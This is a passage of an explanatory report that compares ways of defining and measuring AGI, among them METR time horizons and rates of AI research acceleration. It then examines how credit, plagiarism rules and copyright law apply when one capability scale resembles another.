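| Burnell and colleagues | None published | The missing tests and a human sample |
| Feng and colleagues | Impossible for a model by itself | A particular product and its settings |

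The only firm official verdict in the table comes from OpenAI's safety framework. The table uses this framework instead of Anthropic's because each company rates its own models. The verdict is firm because OpenAI had the authority to give it and had to act on it. It covers one dangerous ability and doesn't help decide whether Astra is AGI.

OpenAI's five levels would allow several ratings for Astra. Astra checked a major proof, so it "can aid in invention" and meets the short definition of an Innovator, Level 4. The fuller description requires new innovations, and checking somebody else's proof doesn't meet that requirement. A Level 3 Agent should be able to spend several days acting on a user's behalf. Evidence that Astra can finish a task that would take a person a week doesn't show that it can do this, since an AI may finish the same task in an afternoon.

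The measure from Hendrycks and colleagues is the most promising of the eight for a quick answer, because its tests exist and anyone may grade them. It would produce a score such as 75 per cent, and any model that can't store new long-term memories would clearly not count as AGI. In his reply to Huang, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus mentioned a test that is precise in a different way. He and Miles Brundage had named ten varied tasks and said in advance that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality, so people can dispute the choice of tasks but not what counts as passing.

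Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) would reject all of this evidence. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, they propose five levels that depend on how a system works inside, such as whether it can revise its knowledge without retraining. They argue that a test score mixes a system's ability to learn with what it saw in training. This objection is strong against tests of knowledge but weaker against ARC-AGI-3, whose puzzles are meant to be unfamiliar. Their levels are also hard to use in practice, because outsiders would need to know how OpenAI built Astra to rate it.

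### Scoring the definitions

Aguilera Briones rated the definitions of AGI instead of the systems. Each definition gets "low", "partial" or "high" on five criteria: whether it can be turned into a test, requires generality, states if autonomy is needed, specifies the standard of comparison, and gives comparable results over time under the same rule.

| Definition | Testable | General | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable |
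|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's efficiency at learning new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position, that no single definition of AGI is possible or desirable, scores low on testability and gets no other ratings. Aguilera Briones does not calculate totals because a total would hide the differences the table is meant to show.

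The audit of who controls each definition is separate from these scores, and good scores don't guarantee independence. OpenAI wrote its charter and can change it internally. Google DeepMind's scheme is public, but its development remains tied to the company. Hendrycks and colleagues used a theory of human abilities that predates the dispute about AI, but they chose the weights and adapted the tests themselves. Chollet's ARC puzzles belong to a public, nonprofit prize programme, but its organisers control the tasks.

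One argument for saying that AI is already AGI is that it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. This argument fails under the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues, Google DeepMind's levels, and Chollet's definition. It succeeds if AGI requires only "many tasks". Under OpenAI's charter, the argument can't be judged without evidence that AI can replace workers on a large scale.

One of those rejections is out of date. Aguilera Briones relied on the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, in which the best entry solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles. After Astra's results on the successor test, poor performance on new puzzles is no longer a good reason to deny that AI is AGI. But we can't tell whether AI meets Chollet's definition, because ARC Prize doesn't specify which score would be enough.

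This also casts some doubt on the "high" for testability. The criterion requires a test whose outcome competent people would agree on, and they can agree that Astra scored 99.9 per cent without agreeing on whether it is AGI. The same rating for Hendrycks and colleagues is generous too, because they expected different graders to reach different totals.

Disagreements like these matter because one person did all the work. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria, gave the scores and picked the argument to test, and admits that nobody knows whether other raters would agree. Aguilera Briones also discloses a professional interest, since the paper supports the author's wider research programme on how countries can control the AI they import. Adding a second rater would be more useful than refining the criteria further. The framework leaves out company safety levels and contract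 clauses, on the grounds that these set a threshold by decision instead of describing what AGI is.

### Task length instead of levels

A continuous measure doesn't require choosing where one level ends and the next begins. In 2023 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, suggested replacing the single threshold of AGI with such a measure, "t-AGI". A system is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time $t$ and the AI has as long as it needs. For example, a one-second AGI would have to beat people's snap answers, and a one-month AGI would have to beat a month of expert work.

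Ngo's definition makes one part of the scale continuous but keeps "most tasks" and "most experts", so it needs the same list of tasks as Google DeepMind's grid. One critic objected that tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. Summarising an enormous book and inventing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but the critic expected AI to manage the first soon and language models never to manage the second. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at the same time, and claimed only that it would do so closer together than people might otherwise expect.

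METR has turned a narrower version of the idea into a measurement. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to their success rates and finds the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. If $h$ is this *time horizon*, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

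$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k},$$

where $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose $h$ is four hours and $k$ is 1. The agent then succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks.

According to METR (2026), the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Two months earlier, Cotra had predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR updated its measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the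 horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

Human time is a ratio scale, so it can support a statement like "tenfold in a year", which an ordinal scale can't. But it isn't a ratio scale of AI ability, because equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

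The trend is also more certain than any single model's horizon. In January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At the current pace, an error of that size amounts to only about four months of progress, so time horizons are better for forecasting than for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

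As with ARC-AGI-3, the result depends on what the model may use. *Think Fast*, an earlier study, measured how well models do without writing out their reasoning. On that study's tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon without written reasoning at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The tasks differ from METR's, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with METR's, but "Astra's time horizon" could mean half an hour or a week if the test isn't named.

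The kind of work also matters. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on tasks with checkable answers is therefore no evidence that a model can do week-long tasks of every other kind, as Ngo's definition would require.

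### Levels by acceleration of AI research

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ranks AI by how much it speeds up the work of the people who build it. A "3x AI" is as useful to an AI company as having its employees think and work three times faster. The measure is continuous, but Greenblatt uses particular multiples as levels. The level above these multiples is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive work, while being at least twice as fast and costing at most five times as much. The level after that is AI that is far better than people at almost everything.

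Greenblatt chose this dimension because AI that speeds up AI research could quickly lead to much stronger AI. The multiple applies to labour, not to overall progress. Researchers who work five times faster still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of computers, so a 5x AI would make progress less than five times faster.

The definition is numerical but hard to test, because it compares a real company with a hypothetical one. Companies now use older models to produce training data for new ones. One reader asked whether a company without such data, but with employees who worked twice as fast, could have built the same models. If not, fairly ordinary models from 2025 might already count as more than 2x. Greenblatt replied that only work employees would typically do should count, and admitted that this made the definition less precise. Another suggestion in the discussion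 was to accept either a doubling of labour or progress at least 1.5 times as fast.

METR has tried to measure the second of these. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They found that Anthropic's version of an index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the looser definition, Anthropic's AI would probably count as a 2x AI.

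Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The result also covers only well-specified tasks, but the opening summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits this limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that by a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, is less than a year away. That date is very uncertain because METR's interval is so wide.

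A continuous measure needs a cutoff once somebody has to act on it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, depends partly on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. In August 2026 the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less sure in the private version of the report. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

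## How credit is assigned when scales resemble each other

Research institutions have rules about when people who borrow from an earlier scale owe credit, while courts decide when borrowing is illegal. Someone who rewords another group's idea without credit may therefore commit plagiarism without breaking copyright law.

### Discoveries that several people make

In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists fight so hard over who was first because science rewards original work mainly with recognition, so a scientist who loses priority loses most of the reward. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz, for example, quarrelled for years over the invention of calculus. Merton didn't think vanity explained these fights, because modest people joined in, and so did bystanders with nothing to gain.

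Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, argued that independent discovery by several people is the normal case. He considered all discoveries "multiples" in principle, so a discovery made by only one person needs explaining. A second person may have been close, for example, but gave up on reading that someone else had got there first. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had already listed about 150 multiples in 1922. The idea that multiples are normal was itself a multiple, since historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all pointed it out (Merton, 1963).

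The strong version of this claim is hard to test, because one can always say of a lone discovery that somebody else would have made it eventually. A weaker version is enough for AI scales, whose makers were working on the same problem in the same few years, with the same chatbots to classify and often with the levels of driving automation in mind. It would be surprising if none of them had independently produced similar scales.

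Names are a poor guide to who came first. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He credited the idea to Merton, so Stigler's law is an example of itself, as LITFL's *Stigler's Law of Eponymy* explains. Poundstone (2017), in *Stigler's Law of Eponymy*, gives the Pythagorean theorem, Venn diagrams and Halley's comet as other examples. The name of Halley's comet is reasonable, though, because Edmond Halley worked out when the comet would return, even if people had been watching it for nearly two thousand years. The name "SAE levels" is similar. SAE took most of the levels from the German institute BASt, but wrote the definitions that regulators went on to use.

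Once an idea is widely known, people also tend to stop citing its source, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation." Few people who write "AGI" cite Gubrud. Those who do give credit often name the person they got the idea from, which may be why a podcast credited Goertzel with coining the term. Merton compared this habit to a palimpsest, a manuscript with its old text scraped off and new text written over it.

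A missing citation matters more when the uncited idea is new, so it means little that SAE doesn't cite Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 list. The omission would have looked much worse if the list had been six months old when SAE wrote its levels.

Merton also warned against finding a forerunner for everything. An earlier writer may have had essentially the same idea, part of it, or only a vague hint of it. The factory scale from the 1950s anticipated the idea of ranking automation, but nobody could have worked out SAE's Level 3 from it.

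### What researchers have to credit

The US Department of Health and Human Services defines plagiarism in its *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) as appropriating another person's "ideas, processes, results, or words, without giving appropriate credit". Because this definition covers ideas as well as words, someone who took Google DeepMind's percentiles and wrote new descriptions for them would still have to credit Morris and colleagues.

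Under the 2024 revision, whose requirements apply from 1 January 2026, unattributed copying of sentences and paragraphs counts as plagiarism if it materially misleads readers about what the author contributed. Plagiarism doesn't include limited use of stock phrases for a common method, reuse of one's own work, or an "authorship or credit dispute", including one between former collaborators. Voss and Goertzel's differing accounts of who coined "AGI" would be a dispute of this kind.

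HHS excludes credit disputes from plagiarism without defining them, although almost any accusation of plagiarism is a dispute about credit in the ordinary sense. The exclusion makes most sense for people who agree that they worked together but disagree about their shares of the credit. If it also covered strangers, it would remove much of the rule against taking ideas.

An institution that accuses someone of misconduct has to show that it more likely than not occurred, and that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Honest error doesn't count as misconduct. If Legg had come across Gubrud's phrase in the 1990s, forgotten it and later believed it was his own, which psychologists call cryptomnesia, he would have been wrong about its origin but not guilty of misconduct.

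The HHS rule covers only biomedical and behavioural research that has public health funding, or applications for that funding, so it probably applies to none of the AI scales. It is still a useful standard because its definition of research misconduct is consistent with the US government's general policy of 2000.

AI researchers publish mostly at conferences with fixed deadlines, and a similar paper may appear while they are finishing their own. The big conferences therefore have rules for concurrent work.

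| Conference | What counts as concurrent | What authors must do about it |
|---|---|---|
| ICML | Work made public less than two months before the deadline | Nothing, though they may discuss it |
| NeurIPS, 2026 | Papers that appeared online after 1 March 2026 | Cite and discuss it, and compare results where feasible |
| ICLR, 2025 | Papers that a peer-reviewed venue published in the last four months | No comparison required |

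NeurIPS (2026) treats preprints and published papers alike, and promises not to reject a submission because of a comparison with concurrent work. ICLR was more lenient because it counted time from a paper's peer-reviewed publication, even if the preprint had already been public for a year. Its guidance was also inconsistent, since its example, from 1 July to a deadline of 1 October, covers only three months.

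A paper that influenced a researcher's work can require a citation however recently it appeared. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires authors to cite publications that significantly influenced their work, and NeurIPS counts any paper that influenced a submission as prior work. At NeurIPS, a researcher who saw a rival's scale a week before the deadline and moved a threshold because of it would have to cite that scale. NeurIPS also gives extra scrutiny to submissions that closely resemble concurrent work.

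Suppose we treat the day a scale first appeared as its submission deadline. Anthropic's 2023 policy came out about six weeks before Levels of AGI, so ICML would call the two concurrent, as Morris and colleagues did. The measure by Hendrycks and colleagues came out five months before the one by Burnell and colleagues, so it would count as prior work at both ICML and NeurIPS. These rules exist to make reviewing fair. They don't show that anyone worked independently, since six weeks is plenty of time to copy a scale.

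### What the law protects

US copyright covers the way an author expresses something, but not "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". A classification is hard to place because it is both a text and an idea about how to divide up a subject. Two federal appeals courts have disagreed about how to separate the two.

The first ruling is *American Dental Association v. Delta Dental Plans Association* (Easterbrook, 1997), from the appeals court in Chicago. The American Dental Association had published a code that gave each dental procedure a number, a short description and a long one. Delta Dental published its own code with most of the same numbers and short descriptions. A lower court had ruled for Delta, holding that no taxonomy can be copyrighted. The judge reasoned that a catalogue of a whole field leaves nothing out, so it involves no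 creative selection. The judge also reasoned that people used the code only because it was useful, and that a committee had written it.

Easterbrook rejected all three arguments. Butterflies can be grouped by colour, wing shape, feeding habits or DNA, and nothing about them determines the choice. The same is true of dental procedures. The association gave number 04267 to a type of guided tissue regeneration, but it could have worded the entry differently, defined it more broadly or put it in the 2500s. "Blood is shed in the ADA's committees about which description is preferable," he wrote. He concluded that both descriptions, and even the numbers, could be copyrighted. He didn't decide whether Delta had infringed the copyright, and he left Delta's other defences, including that it had helped to draft the code, to the lower court.

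The ruling still allowed people to use the code. The association couldn't sue a dentist for recording treatments with it, and Delta could hand out forms for dentists to fill in with the code's numbers. By the same reasoning, anyone may report that a model is at Level 2 of a company's scale.

Boggs (2005), in *ATC Distribution Group, Inc. v. Whatever It Takes Transmissions & Parts, Inc.*, reached the opposite conclusion about a numbering scheme. ATC sold transmission parts from a catalogue that sorted them by brand, transmission and type of part. An employee who had worked on the catalogue left, started a rival company and based its catalogue on an electronic copy of ATC's. The rival didn't contest the copying, but successfully argued that the law didn't protect what it had copied.

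Boggs accepted that a classification can in principle be creative enough for copyright. But he held that ATC's creative decisions, such as making O-rings and sealing rings separate categories, were ideas. Most of them could also be expressed in only one reasonable way, since a part classed as a sealing ring has to be listed with the sealing rings. Under the merger doctrine, the law doesn't protect such an expression, because doing so would protect the idea too. ATC had assigned the numbers themselves more or less at random, and Boggs compared them to a book that its author had "translated" with a random number generator. He also worried that copyright in short numbers would let people control ideas indirectly.

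The dental case and ATC differ partly in their facts, because the dental code came with written descriptions and ATC was mainly claiming numbers and categories. But the judges also disagreed in principle, since Easterbrook treated the choice of where to put a procedure as the author's original work and Boggs would have called it an idea. Boggs found Easterbrook's reasoning about the numbers "rather opaque", and the copyright scholar Patry (2005) thought Boggs's confusion was understandable. The law professor Pamela Samuelson lists the dental case among the close cases.

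The appeals court in Philadelphia came to much the same conclusion as Boggs about numbers. In 2001 Alito, then a judge there, ruled that the part numbers of the company Southco had no copyright. A second panel disagreed in 2003, and the full court reversed that decision the next year, with eight of its 13 judges joining the majority opinion, according to Clayton's *The Merger Doctrine*. In a brief in the case, the Department of Justice pointed out that the Copyright Office refuses to register part numbers and other short phrases. Level names such as "Reasoners" and "Emerging AGI" are probably too short to register as well.

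The four elements of a scale that somebody might take without credit would fare roughly like this:

| Element | Plagiarism, by HHS's definition | US copyright infringement |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a level | Rarely, if it is an ordinary word | Almost certainly not |
| Idea of ranking | Possibly, unless it is common knowledge | No |
| Particular levels and thresholds | Yes | Easterbrook might say yes, Boggs probably no |
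| Wording of the descriptions | Yes, if the copying misleads readers | Yes, if the wording is original and the copying substantial |

Citing a scale's source avoids plagiarism but doesn't replace the copyright owner's permission. A company that bought the rights to a scale and presented it as its own invention would be safe from a copyright claim, but it would still mislead people about who made it.

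### A test for derivation

All of this assumes that somebody knows whether one scale came from another. Where nobody has admitted it, four kinds of evidence help:

1. Dates. The supposed source must have existed first, in the version that contains the shared feature. Many scales have changed since they first appeared, so the date of version 1.0 may be the wrong one.
2. Access. The later group must have been able to see the earlier scale. A citation or a meeting proves this, while publication only makes it possible.
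3. Distinctive details. The two scales should share something that people working separately would be unlikely to choose.
4. Acknowledgement. A clear statement of borrowing usually settles the matter. Silence is weaker evidence, and how weak depends on whether the document is of a kind that normally gives credit.

American courts do something similar in copyright cases. They consider whether the defendant had access to the earlier work and how similar the two works are, and may accept less proof of access if the similarity is striking.

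The third kind of evidence can be put in numbers. Let $D$ mean that the later scale derives from the earlier one, $I$ that it is independent, and $s$ that the two share some feature. Then

$$\frac{P(D\mid s)}{P(I\mid s)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(I)}\times\frac{P(s\mid D)}{P(s\mid I)}.$$

A shared feature is stronger evidence of borrowing when borrowers are much more likely to have it than independent designers. Suppose two scales both have five levels, and the dates and access suggest a 20 per cent chance that one was derived from the other, which is odds of 1 to 4. If 90 per cent of borrowers would keep five levels and half of independent designers would choose five anyway, the match is 1.8 times as likely if there was borrowing. Multiplying the odds by 1.8 raises the chance of derivation to only 31 per cent.

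Suppose instead that both scales define their third level by the same odd condition, such as working unsupervised for exactly 11 days. Perhaps only half of borrowers would keep it, but at most one independent designer in a hundred would think of it. The fraction is then 50, and the chance of derivation rises to about 93 per cent. These inputs are invented, but the two results differ so much that other guesses would rarely close the gap.

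Shared mistakes are even stronger evidence of copying. Rural Telephone, a small company in Kansas, put four fictitious entries in its phone book, and they turned up in a directory published by Feist, which left no real doubt that Feist had copied them. Yet in 1991 the Supreme Court ruled for Feist, because an alphabetical list of names and numbers wasn't original enough for copyright. Proof of copying therefore doesn't settle whether the copying was illegal.

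Burnell and colleagues quoted Gubrud's definition of AGI without the words "industrial or military" and didn't mark the omission. If a later paper has the same unmarked omission, its quotation probably came from Burnell and colleagues, even if the paper cites only Gubrud.

Two mistakes can make a match between scales look like stronger evidence of borrowing than it is. The first is to overlook a common source. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy levels run from 0 to 5, like Google DeepMind's, but they adapted theirs from SAE's, so the numbering is no evidence that they took anything from Google DeepMind. The second is to search for matches and ignore the pairs that don't match. A collection of 20 scales contains 190 pairs, so a coincidence with a one-in-a-hundred chance in each pair should turn up about twice.

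### Three pairs

| | BASt's and SAE's driving levels | Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's levels | Google DeepMind's autonomy levels and those of Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2012 and 2014 | November 2023 and July 2024 | November 2023 and June 2025 |
| Access | Documented | Likely | Documented |
| Distinctive details | Where one level ends and the next begins | None | Two role names |
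| Acknowledgement | Explicit | None | For the general approach |
| Verdict | Derived | Unknown | Partly derived |

SAE acknowledges its debt to BASt, so the pair is a good check on the test, which should detect the debt even without the acknowledgement. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, wrote levels for the same kinds of car at about the same time. It had no separate level for a car that drives itself in limited conditions and never needs a person to take over, while BASt and SAE both did. NHTSA's choice shows that a separate level wasn't inevitable, so its presence in both of the other scales is good evidence that SAE borrowed from BASt.

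Nearly all the evidence that OpenAI took its five levels from Google DeepMind is that both scales have five, and even that requires leaving out DeepMind's Level 0. The scales from BASt, NHTSA, the OECD, and Feng and colleagues also have five levels. OpenAI's definitions contain no percentiles. If they had used DeepMind's thresholds, defining a Reasoner as better than 50 per cent of skilled adults and putting the next two levels at 90 and 99 per cent, coincidence would be very hard to believe. The missing acknowledgement adds little evidence of borrowing, because OpenAI's levels began as a presentation to staff.

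In the third pair, Feng and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's paper as their starting point, but it is unclear how much they took from it. Both scales use "consultant" and "collaborator", but in the opposite order, because Google DeepMind's scale names the AI's role and Feng and colleagues' scale names the user's. Anyone who rewrote Google DeepMind's table to describe the user would get those two names in the order that Feng and colleagues have them.

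This suggests borrowing, but both words are common, and their order follows logically once a group has chosen them. The other three names, operator, approver and observer, have no match in the earlier table. Feng and colleagues had read the earlier paper and may have adapted the two names from it or come up with them on their own, and in either case they credited it.

### Slides, emails and forum posts

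Priority depends on publication, but several of the ideas began in private. OpenAI's levels, for example, may have existed as a draft for a month or a year before Bloomberg published them. If a draft from before November 2023 were found, it would show that OpenAI hadn't taken the levels from Google DeepMind's paper, but it wouldn't give OpenAI priority. Similarly, Newton worked out his version of calculus before Leibniz did, but Leibniz published first.

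People at other companies may have seen a scale even if it was kept private. Some of the employees who left ATC for its rival took copies of customer lists and pricing reports. AI researchers often move between companies. One who remembers a slide from an old job may reproduce it without a citation, perhaps unknowingly, and outsiders are unlikely to find out.

In the seventeenth century, scientists who weren't ready to publish a discovery sometimes protected their claim to it with an anagram. Robert Hooke published his law of springs this way in 1676 and explained it two years later. A company could do the same today by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of a document, which reveals nothing about the contents but lets anyone check later that the document hasn't changed. Few companies would do this for a slide that names five levels.

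Forum and blog posts are public and usually have a date, so they should count for priority. Ngo proposed t-AGI in one, and Mitchell and colleagues adapted their agent levels from another, which they credited. But people can edit old posts, websites disappear, and researchers who search only for papers will miss posts. Conference rules are unclear about whether posts count. ICML refers to "works that have been made public", which would include a forum post, whereas NeurIPS refers to "papers". HHS's definition of plagiarism doesn't require publication, so using an idea from a blog post or even a conversation without credit could be plagiarism.

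Researchers can make credit easier to assign by recording when they read a source, as Morris and colleagues did for Anthropic's policy. An access date in the reference list shows that they had seen the policy by then, even if the policy later changes.

### Whether common words matter more than credit

Engineers and regulators who use these scales may not care who thought of the words first, because they need words that mean the same thing to everyone. The American Dental Association, which wanted people to use its code, made a version of this argument in court. It objected to Delta's edition partly because small changes to a standard vocabulary make it harder for professionals to understand each other. AI already has this problem, since "A2" means different things in at least four scales for agents.

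The pursuit of credit may partly explain why researchers invent new scales instead of adopting existing ones. A researcher who invents a scale gets a paper and perhaps hundreds of citations, while one who adopts somebody else's gets neither. Companies have a further reason to avoid a rival's scale, since using it would advertise the rival and let it decide how they are compared. SAE's committee instead started from BASt's levels, changed what it thought necessary, and made the result available for free.

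SAE shows that a scale can credit an earlier one and still become a common vocabulary. It acknowledged BASt in a few sentences, and this didn't stop anyone from using the levels. A precise citation can also protect a vocabulary by identifying which version a writer means. "Sheridan's levels", for example, is ambiguous because people drop the date.

Money is a more serious obstacle. The American Medical Association and Underwriters Laboratories, among others, told Easterbrook's court that they relied on copyright to recover the cost of producing their classifications. Recovering the cost hardly matters for most AI scales, since companies and universities have already paid for the work and want people to adopt it. It could matter for an expensive measure like the one Burnell and colleagues propose, which needs private tests and a large sample of people.

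Credit also affects how much weight a reader should give to agreement between scales. *Classics in Historiography of Science* explains that Merton thought multiple discoveries were useful to science partly because they help confirm that a discovery is true. The same applies to thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI both worry about a model that helps people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. If their experts arrived at this threshold separately, the agreement is some evidence that it is a sensible place to draw the line. If one company took it from the other, a regulator who counts them as two independent opinions overestimates the support for it.
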